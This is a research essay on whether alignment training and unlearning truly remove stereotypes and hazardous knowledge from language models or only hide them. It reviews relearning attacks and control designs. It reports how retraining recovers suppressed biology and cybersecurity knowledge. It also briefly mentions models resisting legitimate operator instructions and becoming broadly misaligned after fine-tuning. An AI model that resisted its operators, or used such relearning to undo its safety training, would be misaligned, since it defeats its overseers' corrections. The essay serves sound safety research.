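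They used four datasets of multiple-choice questions, each split into five groups of 157. Four groups formed T, with 628 questions, and the fifth was V. The questions in *Years* were about the dates of twentieth-century events. Those in *MMLU* came from a general exam and covered subjects with little in common. *WMDP-Deduped* covered hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and they kept only 785 of its original 3,260 questions because so many might overlap. *Random Birthdays* contained invented names paired with random birth years, so they had to fine-tune the model on these pairs before it could unlearn them.

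Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. One combined gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with normal training on other text. Another, RMU, disrupted the model's internal activity when it processed those facts, and the third trained it on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger limited the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. They then calculated

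recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

For the three datasets of facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of the information had been hidden rather than removed. For Random Birthdays, the rate was again high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods. Even after complete removal, guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so a rate of 35% is not far above what guessing would produce.

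Deeb and Roger also gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birthdays. The best accuracy they could get on V was 31.2%, so training on T had taught the model little or nothing about V. This makes the high recovery after RMU hard to explain as relearning. This control is the strongest part of their evidence for recovery, but they could build it only because they had invented the birthdays. Any comparable model would already have been trained on text about the events in Years.

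Independence is also easy to get wrong. An early version of the birthday data accidentally repeated some names with different birth years, and retraining recovered the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods.

### Why the facts come back together

The retraining test has since become a common measure of unlearning, used for example in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025). Xiao, Xu and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). RMU lowered the model's accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining on other questions then raised it to 54.6%.

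Random drift is unlikely to explain the recovery. In Stone and Jupp's theory, the recovered share of the error is roughly the number of relearned associations divided by the number of weights. For 628 facts and eight billion weights, that would be almost nothing. The theory describes linear networks, and a language model isn't one, but the observed recovery is so much larger than predicted that it probably has another cause.

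Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that unlearning creates a shared *inhibitor*, a mechanism that blocks all the unwanted facts, and that retraining on some of them disables it, so the rest return. Xiao and colleagues give a similar explanation based on the model's internal activity. They found that unlearning mostly changes a few directions of activity that many facts share. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change in those directions, but much less of the change in directions that vary little across facts.

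Alignment training could work the same way. In the nurse case, it might have added a general tendency to balance men and women in stories about work. Retraining on anecdotes about nurses would then weaken this tendency, and the model might go back to making secretaries women too.

### Stereotypes are not like birthdays

Relearning would produce the same result. If a model learns from new stories that people from a certain town are lazy, its knowledge of stereotypes may be enough to make it portray them as unpunctual and bad with money too.

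Suppose retraining has a 90% chance of bringing back all five held-out items if the suppressed model kept them. If the items are random birth years with four options each, a model that kept nothing has a (1/4)⁵ chance, or about 0.1%, of getting all five right. If the items are stereotyped jobs, such as midwife and secretary, a model that has learned only the general stereotype might have, say, an 80% chance of getting all five right by applying the pattern in the jobs used for retraining.

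| | Five birth years | Five stereotyped jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five return under recovery | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that all five return under relearning | 0.1% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | about 920 | about 1.1 |

Adding five more birth years raises the likelihood ratio to about 940,000. The ratio for jobs stays at about 1.1 with five more jobs if a model adopts the whole stereotype at once, because it then gets the extra jobs right too.

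Emergent misalignment is a real case of such spread. Someone who treated the narrow training data as T and everything else as V could have mistaken it for the release of suppressed malice, even in the version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. Feng and colleagues found that spread can also occur among facts that look independent, such as those about TOFU's invented authors.

The definition of removal has the same problem. If *Y* is whether people associate nursing with women or with men, the weights should reveal it after successful alignment training, because the model is supposed to keep its stereotype knowledge. A definition for attitudes would have to hold that knowledge fixed. Let *A* be whether the original model had the attitude, and *K* its stereotype knowledge. The condition would then be

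I(*U*(θ); *A* | *K*) = 0

meaning that among models with the same stereotype knowledge, the weights don't reveal which ones used to have the attitude. Even this is probably too strict. A leftover turn of phrase from the old stories would violate it without affecting how the model treats nurses.

### Possible repairs

One fix is to test for quirks of the original attitude, such as the accidental habit of making pharmacists men. Researchers would need a copy of the model from before alignment training to find these habits, and would have to check that the training suppressed them. They should also compare several models trained on the same text from different random starting points. A habit that all of them share probably comes from the text, so a model could know about it without having had it.

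This repair needs a fair number of odd habits, because each one either reappears or doesn't. If a model had never had any of 20 habits, but each had an even chance of appearing anyway, 15 or more would appear about 2% of the time. With only five habits, all five would appear by chance about 3% of the time. The true chance for each habit may not be even, so researchers would have to measure it in a control.

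Another fix is to make the attitudes arbitrary. A researcher could invent 200 towns and toss a coin for each to decide whether the model is trained to portray its people as generous or mean. After suppressing all 200 attitudes, the researcher would retrain the model on 160 towns and test it on the other 40. Because the coin tosses are independent, the attitudes for the 160 towns can't be used to predict the rest. This is close to the birthday experiment, with attitudes instead of dates.

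The attitudes are independent between towns but not within one. Ten traits of a single town would be independent only if the researcher chose each one at random, and traits chosen that way would hardly form a stereotype. Real stereotypes fail the independence requirement because their traits fit together. Invented attitudes also have to be taught by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's fine-tuned birthdays were less recoverable than pretrained facts under two of the three methods. A failure to recover attitudes towards invented towns would therefore be little evidence about whether the nurse stereotype can be recovered.

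A third option is to accept that items are related and subtract the spread that a control shows. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, did this for knowledge-graph embeddings, models that store facts as links between entities such as people and places. These facts predict one another, so even a model retrained without the deleted ones infers some of them during later training. Fazel and colleagues therefore defined

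leakage = (*u*_after − *u*_before) − (*r*_after − *r*_before)

where *u* is the unlearned model's score on the deleted facts, *r* is the retrained model's score, and both models get the same further training. On one standard dataset and type of embedding, the better of two existing unlearning methods had a leakage equal to 76% of the knowledge it should have erased. The rest of its gain was no more than a model without that history would have made.

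In the nurse case, suppose both models write midwives as women in 50% of stories before training on the anecdotes. Afterwards the suppressed model does so in 80% and the control in 72%, so the leakage is 8 percentage points. Deeb and Roger report a margin of error of up to 5.5 points for accuracies measured over two runs of 157 questions. The difference between two such accuracies has a margin of nearly 8 points, so this leakage would be barely distinguishable from noise. The gap would also disappear if both models reached 95%, so researchers should measure it repeatedly from the start of retraining. The control must still have the same stereotype knowledge as the suppressed model.

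### When nothing comes back

A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) gives a mathematical example. The networks are again linear, but forgetting now shrinks every weight towards zero by the same proportion. On average, relearning some of the associations then makes the others worse. If the weights have halved, the network has lost no information, because doubling them restores every association perfectly. Yet by the paper's formula, relearning half of the associations roughly doubles the squared error on the rest.

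Deeb and Roger suggested that retraining a language model on some facts might leave others hidden if unlearning had hidden each fact in a separate part of the model. They tried to produce this separation by making a model hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's, but retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

Qian and colleagues had more success. They divided hazardous-knowledge questions into sets A, B and C, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to unlearn A while keeping B and C, then to unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally to unlearn all three. They expected this to create one inhibitor for A, another for A and B, and a third for all three sets. Retraining on B should then disable the second and third inhibitors but leave the first, which would keep A blocked. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions after unlearning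 with RMU, both in the ordinary way and in these stages. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Retrained on | Tested on | Ordinary, retrained on questions | Layered, retrained on questions | Layered, retrained on raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | C | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 36% |

After retraining on questions from C, the layered model showed almost no sign of A. Retraining it on raw text about C, or on questions from B, brought some of A back. Unless the new material contained answers to A, the 26% reflected a weak test rather than successful removal.

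The result is even harder to interpret if developers designed their method to pass the test. With Xiao and colleagues' best combination of methods, the model scored 25.9% on the cybersecurity questions, and retraining raised this only to 31.6%. The combination works by concentrating the changes in directions that retraining barely reverses. This may have destroyed the information or hidden it from this kind of retraining.

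Alignment training often happens in rounds, which could produce layers by accident. If developers corrected a model's stereotype about nurses first and its stereotype about secretaries a year later, retraining on new stories about secretaries might not bring back the stereotype about nurses, while retraining on stories about nurses might bring back both. A test of held-out recovery should therefore try several choices of T, in more than one format, before anyone takes a negative result to mean the attitude is gone.

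## What can a model never trained on the attitude tell us?

A *never-trained control* is a model that never acquired the attitude but gets the same fine-tuning as the suppressed model. If the suppressed model takes up the attitude sooner than an otherwise similar control, its earlier training has had an effect. Researchers have built such controls for language models, mostly by filtering the pretraining data. But these controls usually lack both the attitude and knowledge of its subject, so they are more useful for studying facts than stereotypes.

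### Two learning curves

In the nurse case, a researcher would train both models on the hospital anecdotes in the same order, pausing every few steps to ask each model for new stories. Each model's learning curve is the share of nurses in its stories who are women, plotted against the number of anecdotes it has been trained on.

Choosing the control is hard. A model whose pretraining data contained nothing linking nurses to women would lack the knowledge as well as the attitude. If it learned the attitude more slowly than the suppressed model, we couldn't tell from the curves whether the missing knowledge or the missing attitude had slowed it down.

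### Four histories for an invented group

Separating these causes requires control over everything the models read about a group. The following design is a proposal derived from this problem, and its numbers are invented. Researchers make up an island people, the Orlans, and a stereotype that Orlans are stingy. They then give four copies of one model different histories:

- The *blank* model reads about Orlan fishing, cooking and weather, but nothing about Orlans and money.
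- The *informed* model reads that people on the mainland think Orlans are stingy, with plenty of the mainlanders' jokes and stories.
- The *suppressed* model learns to make Orlans stingy in its own stories without a cue, and then gets alignment training until it stops.
- The *untouched* model learns the same habit and gets no alignment training.

All four models then train on the same new stories about stingy Orlans. After every ten stories, the researchers ask each model to write about a group of friends, one of them an Orlan, splitting a restaurant bill, and record how often the Orlan avoids paying. The table shows how many training stories each model might need before the Orlan avoids paying in half of its answers.

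| Model | If relearning is right | If recovery is right |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 300 | 300 |
| Informed | 100 | 100 |
| Suppressed | 100 | 30 |
| Untouched | 0 | 0 |

If relearning is right, the informed and suppressed models will have the same curve. If recovery is right, the suppressed model's curve will rise above the informed model's almost at once and move towards the untouched model's level. If the suppressed model needed 70 stories, that would suggest a mixture, in which having held the attitude before reduced the number needed by 30. Comparing only the suppressed and blank models would show a large gap even if relearning were entirely right.

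The model that was never trained out of the attitude shows that the attitude was learned and would have lasted. It also keeps the original attitude's accidental details, which the researchers could look for when the attitude returns in the suppressed model.

Before the test, the blank, informed and suppressed models should portray Orlans as stingy at the same low rate. The informed and suppressed models should also do equally well on questions about what mainlanders think. The blank and informed models need the same alignment training as the suppressed model, although they have nothing to suppress.

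Building the informed model could be hard, because it has to see as much material about stingy Orlans as the suppressed model did, and reading it may be enough to give it the attitude. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that models can pick up behaviour from descriptions of it. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data that differed only in what it said about AI. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios in which they played an AI assistant. The model trained on unaltered data chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, amounting to about 1% of the data, reduced this to 9%, while documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%.

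Those documents described the role that the models later played, so reports of what mainlanders think about Orlans might have less effect. Researchers would still have to test the informed model's default behaviour, and perhaps add neutral stories about Orlans until it matched the blank model's.

### Filtered pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built the equivalent of the blank model for dangerous biology. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained several entries from a list of suspicious terms. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. For comparison, they applied *circuit breaking*, a later stage of training that scrambles the model's internal activity on an unwanted topic, to a model pretrained on the unfiltered data.

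They then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted biology. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as with existing post-training methods. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is still not many, and that someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands.

They also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the biology. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge, but the filtered models didn't improve. So the articles hadn't taught the models the answers, and circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in the weights.

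Comparing a blank model with a suppressed one is enough for biology, because the knowledge itself is what the developers want to remove. The first experiment would be ambiguous for stereotypes, but the WikiText experiment would apply better, since general articles wouldn't teach either model about Orlans.

Filtering may also work less well against attitudes than against facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on text filtered for toxicity. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be toxic without precise knowledge, but can answer a virology question only if it has learned particular facts from a small number of documents.

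If they are right, even a blank model might learn a simple prejudice almost as fast as a suppressed model regains one. That would support the case for relearning, because a model could acquire the prejudice quickly without ever having held it. But an inconsistent advantage is weaker evidence for relearning than two matching curves would be, and a filter for toxic text probably leaves plenty of milder hostility in the training data.

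### Toxic text and better suppression

A model's pretraining also affects how well alignment training works on it, which makes a fair starting point harder to arrange. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. Each version then continued prompts about 13 demographic groups, and an automatic tool scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

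Before alignment training, the version without 4chan text scored 41.4 and the version with 10% scored 49.5. The order reversed afterwards:

| Share of 4chan text | Toxicity after training on example answers | Toxicity after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 38.86 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 33.91 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 27.45 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 26.88 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 29.34 |

Li and colleagues think that models exposed to more toxic text represent toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. In support, they found that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity identified toxic text more accurately if the model had trained on 4chan.

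After preference training, the 10% version scored more than 11 points lower than the 0% version. Comparing how fast the two rebound would require matching their scores first, as Huang and colleagues did in their re-exposure experiments. Li and colleagues measured suppression rather than rebound, so their results don't show whether the better-behaved model also reverts faster.

The version without 4chan text is also a poor never-trained control. It scored 41.4, not far below 49.5, so removing the most toxic source hadn't removed the behaviour. Ordinary web text and the prompts were evidently enough to produce much of it.

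### The same fine-tuning after different pretraining

Tice and colleagues came closer to the comparison a rebound study needs. They gave all four models the same alignment training and then the same further fine-tuning. Alignment training reduced the differences between the models but didn't remove them. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on extra documents about good AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unmodified data. The model trained on extra documents about bad AIs ended up better behaved than the one trained on unmodified data, which resembles the reversal Li and colleagues found.

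Tice and colleagues then trained the models for one further round on about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models stayed roughly where alignment training had left them, and the team saw no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues had reported. If alignment training had only covered up what the models learned in pretraining, this harmless material might have brought it back. But the alignment data dealt mainly with misuse and toxic language, while the test scenarios were about deception and seeking power, so there may have been less suppression to undo than in an experiment that targeted the tested behaviour directly.

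In another round, they fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. No kind of pretraining gave consistent protection. Every model became broadly misaligned, including the filtered model, whose pretraining data excluded most text about AI. After training on bad medical advice, one copy of the filtered model recommended strictly enforcing gender roles and giving men most of the decision-making power.

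So a model can start behaving like a bad AI without having read much about bad AIs, as a supporter of relearning would expect. But the filter targeted text about AIs and other non-human minds and left human villains and sexists in the data, so the filtered model had still learned a lot about malice, though little about AI. The comparison also used misalignment rates after fine-tuning, and models with similar final rates may have reached them at different speeds.

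### The same answers from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made the most direct comparison between models that behave alike but were trained differently. They trained a small model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's output probabilities on both languages until their outputs nearly matched. They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the control in the same way.

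The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the control, while the new network learned it at about the control's speed. This held at every learning rate they tried. They found the same pattern with models that had learned multiplication and division and then imitated a model that had learned only addition and subtraction.

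Models with different pasts can therefore give nearly identical answers, as the strongest form of recovery requires. However, the models here retained the ability to read Korean or multiply, and the survival of knowledge and abilities is also consistent with relearning. The control had never learned Korean, so it corresponds to the blank model. An equivalent experiment for Orlans would train the suppressed model to imitate the informed one and then compare their curves.

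Researchers could build a practical control for an existing model by *distillation*, which means training a new network to imitate the model's outputs. Lee and colleagues distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, and the new networks relearned the unwanted material much more slowly than the models they had copied. In the nurse case, a distilled copy of the suppressed model would write the same balanced stories and, if the distillation data included questions about stereotypes, give the same answers about what people think of nurses. If the suppressed model then responded faster to the anecdotes than the copy did, the difference would point to something in its weights that didn't show in its answers.

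Such a copy would inherit any remnant of the attitude that shows in the original model's outputs. If the suppressed model still strongly stereotypes nurses in 1% of its stories, a faithful copy will too, and both will have a head start over the informed model. Equal curves would therefore rule out a hidden remnant but not a weak visible one. The copy may also be a worse model in general. Lee and colleagues found that how well distillation worked could depend on how well the original model kept its other abilities.

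Copying everything into a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They replaced the suppressed model's weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*

where *N* is random noise, β sets its strength, and α determines how much of the old network is lost. They then trained the damaged network to give the suppressed model's answers again. With a larger α, the repair took longer and the model relearned the unwanted material more slowly. For Korean, even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

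A researcher could use this to look for a hidden attitude by making several repaired copies, each with a different α. If the copies all wrote the same stories about nurses but rebounded more slowly as α increased, the old weights probably contained part of the attitude. The researcher would have to check that the damage hadn't made the copies slower to learn in general.

### Controls that aren't blank

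A never-trained control can give the right answers without having learned them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, tested this by questioning a model trained on all of TOFU's invented authors except those to be forgotten. Another model judged whether each answer revealed specific information about an excluded author that couldn't be guessed from the question. It found such information in 23.75% of the answers to direct questions and 3.6% of the answers to indirect ones, compared with 98.25% and 15.6% for a model trained on all the authors.

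One question asked how an author's home city, Baku, had inspired his work. The correct answer mentioned its rich culture, history and bustling life, and the control model's answer mentioned its rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere. The control had learned how TOFU's authors tend to talk about their home cities. Similarly, a model that had never seen a nurse described as a woman might still describe nurses as women because it associates caring for people with women. An arbitrary trait would be harder to guess. For example, a model shouldn't be able to infer that the Orlans are stingy from the fact that they are islanders or fishermen.

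Models can also do well on multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy on their original biology test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also found that training on deliberately false biology often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit patterns in the test. Researchers need to measure a control's score both before and after the fine-tuning, preferably with stories rather than multiple-choice questions.

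A model never trained on an attitude can also seem to have it. Tice and colleagues found that their filtered model scored as more narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic on a personality test than the model trained on unmodified data. They think the filtered model had learned too little about how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to random, and random answers score fairly badly on this test.

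Their filter also removed a lot of unrelated text. They wanted it to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people while removing less than 10% of the data. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, often because they contained technical terms such as "machine learning". One was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking. A filter for the nurse stereotype would be at least as imprecise, because it would have to remove a large share of writing about hospitals and families. The resulting model might then learn slowly from hospital anecdotes simply because it knew little about hospitals.

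General ability can differ too. After alignment training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard tests, and the model with unmodified data averaged 49%. The model with extra documents about good AIs averaged 45%, and on one test of everyday physical reasoning it scored 55% against 66%. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be chance. A researcher comparing learning curves would need several models per history to measure how much models with the same history differ.

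### Instilled and pretrained attitudes

The Orlan design has another weakness if researchers instil the attitude by fine-tuning. A model learns the nurse stereotype during pretraining, from many different contexts, mixed in with everything else it learns about work, illness and families. An attitude learned from a few thousand similar stories may be easier to remove.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared the two kinds of learning in models that process both images and text. The models already recognised real people and landmarks from pretraining, and the researchers fine-tuned them to recognise fictitious ones as well. They then applied the same unlearning method with the same settings to both groups. Performance on the fictitious people and landmarks collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones declined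 much more slowly. Averaged over eight unlearning methods, the difference was smaller but in the same direction.

They also give a mathematical argument. For something learned by fine-tuning, a cost-free solution exists, which is to go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. For something learned in pretraining, there is no such earlier version to return to. Let γ be how far the model's score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall, and *K* the most that this score can change per unit of movement in the weights. Under their assumptions, the model's score on other knowledge falls by at least

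μγ²/(2*K*²) − ε₀γ/*K*

where μ measures how severely moving the weights harms other knowledge, and ε₀ limits how much a small move could improve it. With μ = 1, *K* = 2, ε₀ = 0.05 and γ = 0.4, the minimum loss is 0.01. If γ doubles to 0.8, the minimum loss rises to 0.06.

This argument assumes most of what it is meant to show, because the term with μ presupposes that changing the weights damages other knowledge. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Even though some weights would remove fine-tuned knowledge without damaging other knowledge, an unlearning method may not find them. The experiments are better evidence, but the models had probably seen the real landmarks far more often than the fictitious ones, so the two differ in more than when the models learned them. The fine-tuning also changed only a small set of added weights, and Chew and colleagues caution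 that fine-tuning the whole model might give different results.

Still, their results suggest how to interpret the Orlan experiment. If the suppressed model learned no faster than the informed one, the alignment training might have erased the attitude only because it was shallow, and would have merely hidden one learned in pretraining. We could then infer little about pretrained stereotypes, such as those about nurses. If the suppressed model learned faster, even a shallow attitude would have left a trace, which would strengthen the case that pretrained stereotypes are recovered.

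A better version of the experiment would mix the texts about Orlans into pretraining. Each of the large models that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 processor-hours on high-end chips, but Li and colleagues needed at most 192 for each of their smaller models, so four training histories at that smaller scale would take fewer than 800. The researchers could also add the same texts at the start of pretraining in some models and at the end in others. If the attitudes learned early rebounded faster after equal suppression, experiments that instil attitudes by fine-tuning would probably underestimate recovery. However, a model that small might not distinguish what mainlanders think of Orlans from how it should portray them, in which case the informed model would acquire the attitude.

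## What does teaching an unrelated attitude add?

Suppose a suppressed model goes back to portraying nurses as women after fewer anecdotes than its control needs. It may have kept part of the old attitude, but it may also now pick up any attitude more quickly. Teaching both models an attitude that neither has held helps distinguish these explanations. If the suppressed model learns that attitude faster too, some of its speed comes from learning attitudes faster in general.

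Alignment training could have this general effect by making the model easy to steer, since the model has already had thousands of examples of changing how it portrays people. It could also have taught the model to be restrained about groups in general, and any sufficiently one-sided stories would break that restraint. Giving the control model the same alignment training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The control had no attitude to change, so the training may have altered its weights less.

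A general effect could also make a model learn more slowly. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) points out that safety behaviour can be fragile under fine-tuning while particular decisions resist even a legitimate instruction from the company running the model. In some conditions, light fine-tuning increased this resistance instead of reducing it. The effect seemed to depend on the subject and on the direction of the change, so teaching only one unrelated attitude is probably not enough.

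### Savings

In *Memory* (1885), the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how well he remembered lists of nonsense syllables by timing how quickly he could relearn them. *Savings* is the reduction in learning time, as a share of the original time. If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 12 minutes to relearn the next day, the saving is 40%. In *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (2023), Murre and Chessa give his actual saving after 24 hours as about 34%.

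Researchers can't time how long a language model first took to learn the nurse stereotype, because it did so during pretraining, along with everything else. A control has to stand in for the first learning:

saving = 1 − (examples the suppressed model needs) / (examples the control needs)

A saving of zero means the suppressed model's history gave it no advantage, and a negative saving means its history was a disadvantage.

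Ebbinghaus faced a similar problem to steering. People get better at learning nonsense syllables with practice, so some of the time saved in relearning an old list may come from skill at learning lists. To reduce this effect, he practised for a long time before starting his experiments. He could also have learned a fresh list on the same day he relearned the old one and compared the two. Teaching a model an unrelated attitude provides the same comparison.

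Murre and Chessa also discuss an objection that savings of different sizes are comparable only if learning proceeds at a steady rate. Ebbinghaus apparently did learn at a steady rate. As he went from 0 to 64 repetitions on the first day, his learning time on the second day fell almost in a straight line, from 1,270 seconds to 454. A model's learning curve may be steeper in some places than in others, so researchers should calculate the saving at several levels of the attitude.

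### Reacquisition after extinction

Animal psychologists have made this kind of comparison for decades. A rabbit that has learned that a tone comes before a shock near its eye closes its inner eyelid when it hears the tone. If the tone then repeats without the shock, the response fades, which is called *extinction*. *Reacquisition* is the return of the response when the shock follows the tone again.

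Scavio, Ross and McLeod (1983), in *Perseveration of associative strength in rabbit nictitating membrane response conditioning*, gave groups of six rabbits between 0 and 240 pairings of tone and shock. After ten days of rest, these rabbits heard the tone alone 480 times. Another group spent the same sessions in the apparatus with no tones or shocks. Then every rabbit received 240 pairings. The table shows how often the rabbits responded to the tone in this last stage.

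| Earlier experience | Responses in the last stage |
|---|---|
| No tones or shocks | 73% |
| 480 tones alone | 50% |
| 3 pairings, then 480 tones | 70% |
| 15 pairings, then 480 tones | 88% |
| 45 pairings, then 480 tones | 96% |
| 150 pairings, then 480 tones | 96% |
| 240 pairings, then 480 tones | 93% |

Rabbits with 15 or more early pairings did better than rabbits with no history, so extinction hadn't erased what they learned. Even exactly 15 pairings left a trace, although the rabbits given that many had responded only 3% of the time during them, about as often as untrained rabbits moved the eyelid anyway.

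Whether three pairings left a trace depends on the control. The rabbits that had them did no better than rabbits with no history. But hearing 480 tones alone made untrained rabbits much slower to learn, and three early pairings were enough to cancel that effect. The right control for a suppressed model is the equivalent of the rabbits that heard only the tones, which is a model given the suppressing treatment with nothing to suppress.

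An experiment on rats comes closest to testing an unrelated attitude. *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear*, from Lattal's group, describes four groups of rats that each received a single shock in the same chamber. One group had previously learned and then lost a fear of that chamber. Another had the same history in a different chamber. The other two had spent equal time in one chamber or the other without shocks. In a later test, both groups with a history of fear froze more than the two without, so earlier fear learning had a general effect. The rats that had previously feared the test chamber froze the most, which suggests that some of the effect was specific to that chamber.

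A general advantage in learning may not show until training starts. In *Transfer across CS-US intervals and sensory modalities in classical conditioning*, Kehoe and Holt (1984) trained rabbits to respond to a tone or a light and then switched them to the other signal. On four test trials before the new training, these rabbits responded 8% of the time, compared with 5% for rabbits that had only sat in the apparatus. In the new training, the experienced rabbits gave their first response after about 16 trials and their tenth only a few trials later, well ahead of the others. Matching models on their starting scores therefore can't replace a baseline that uses an unrelated attitude, because two models can start with the same score and still differ in how fast they learn anything. In *Learning to learn in conditioning and extinction in humans*, Balea, Sanjuán and Nelson (2018) found that people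 also learned faster about a new stimulus after conditioning and extinction with another one.

Relearning isn't always fast. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, argues that extinction adds new learning and leaves the old in place, so the signal has two meanings and the situation determines which one the animal acts on. After many extinction trials, animals can take longer to relearn a fear than they took to learn it, even when other tests show that the original learning has survived. Bouton's best evidence against erasure is that an extinguished fear can return without any relearning, because time has passed or because the animal has moved to another place.

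*Savings in classical conditioning in the rabbit* (Weidemann and Kehoe, 2003) helps explain the slow cases. In rabbits with only a little initial training, longer extinction slowed both relearning of the old signal and learning of a new one. Even after extended extinction, training with the new signal revived the response to the old one. Measuring only relearning could have made a general slowdown look like erasure. A model trained for a long time to treat all groups evenly could produce the same misleading result, though rabbits are a poor guide to how language models store attitudes.

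### Separating the general saving

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation. Each one is how many examples a model needs before it expresses the attitude in a set share of its stories.

| Attitude | Suppressed model | Control | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses are women | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| Unrelated attitude | 90 | 100 | 10% |

The suppressed model's general advantage accounts for 10 percentage points, which leaves 50 that are specific to the nurse stereotype. That 50-point estimate combines the errors of four measurements. If each count has a standard error of 10 examples, the estimate has a standard error of about 17 points.

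Subtraction may also be the wrong calculation. If being easy to steer reduces the examples needed for every attitude by the same proportion, a suppressed model with no special history would need 90 examples to learn the nurse stereotype. The actual suppressed model needed 40, which is 56% fewer. The choice of method matters more when the general effect is large. Suppose the suppressed model needed 20 examples for the nurse stereotype and 50 for the unrelated attitude, while the control needed 100 for each. The reduction beyond the general effect would be 30 percentage points by subtraction and 60% by the proportional method. In the earlier blend of two kinds of writer, each example multiplies the odds by a larger factor when the model is more steerable. This shortens all learning by the same proportion, which supports the proportional method.

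The baseline can also reveal recovery that a single comparison would miss. Suppose both models need 100 anecdotes about nurses, so the saving is zero, but the suppressed model needs 150 examples of the unrelated attitude and the control needs 100. The suppressed model is slower in general but learns the attitude toward nurses as quickly as the control, so something in its history must be helping it.

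Teaching an unrelated attitude corrects for how easily the model learns, but the 50 points in the table could still come from stereotype knowledge that the control lacks. Only a control with the same knowledge can correct for that. Suppose such a control, like the informed model in the four-history design, needs only 45 anecdotes. The saving on nurses then falls to 11%, about the same as the general saving, which leaves nothing for recovery to explain.

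### The reversed stereotype

The easiest baseline to build is the opposite attitude. Swapping the names and pronouns in the hospital anecdotes makes the nurses men and leaves the length, wording and syntax almost unchanged. Matching the syntax matters because unlearned models recovered names more readily from questions of the same form than from questions on the same topic. The two attitudes start at the same rate only if the suppressed model makes half its nurses women. If it makes 60% of them women, the reversed attitude starts at 40%.

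The reverse of an attitude is closely related to it, so any remnant of the old stereotype would speed up the return of female nurses and slow down the learning of male ones. If the suppressed model needed 130 examples to learn the reverse and the control needed 100, the saving would be −30%. Subtracting that from 60% would give 90 points, which counts the same remnant twice. In *Action selection performance of a reconfigurable basal ganglia inspired model*, a simulation of brain circuits that choose actions, the network learned a new set of responses more easily after longer extinction of the old set. The developers' balanced stories could also have given the suppressed model direct practice at writing male nurses.

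Still, the direction of the effect helps distinguish the two explanations. A model that is easy to steer should learn both attitudes faster, whereas a model with a remnant should learn one faster and the other more slowly.

Models also see some attitudes more often than their opposites in training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. The political stances in the data correlated with those the models expressed (0.88 on average).

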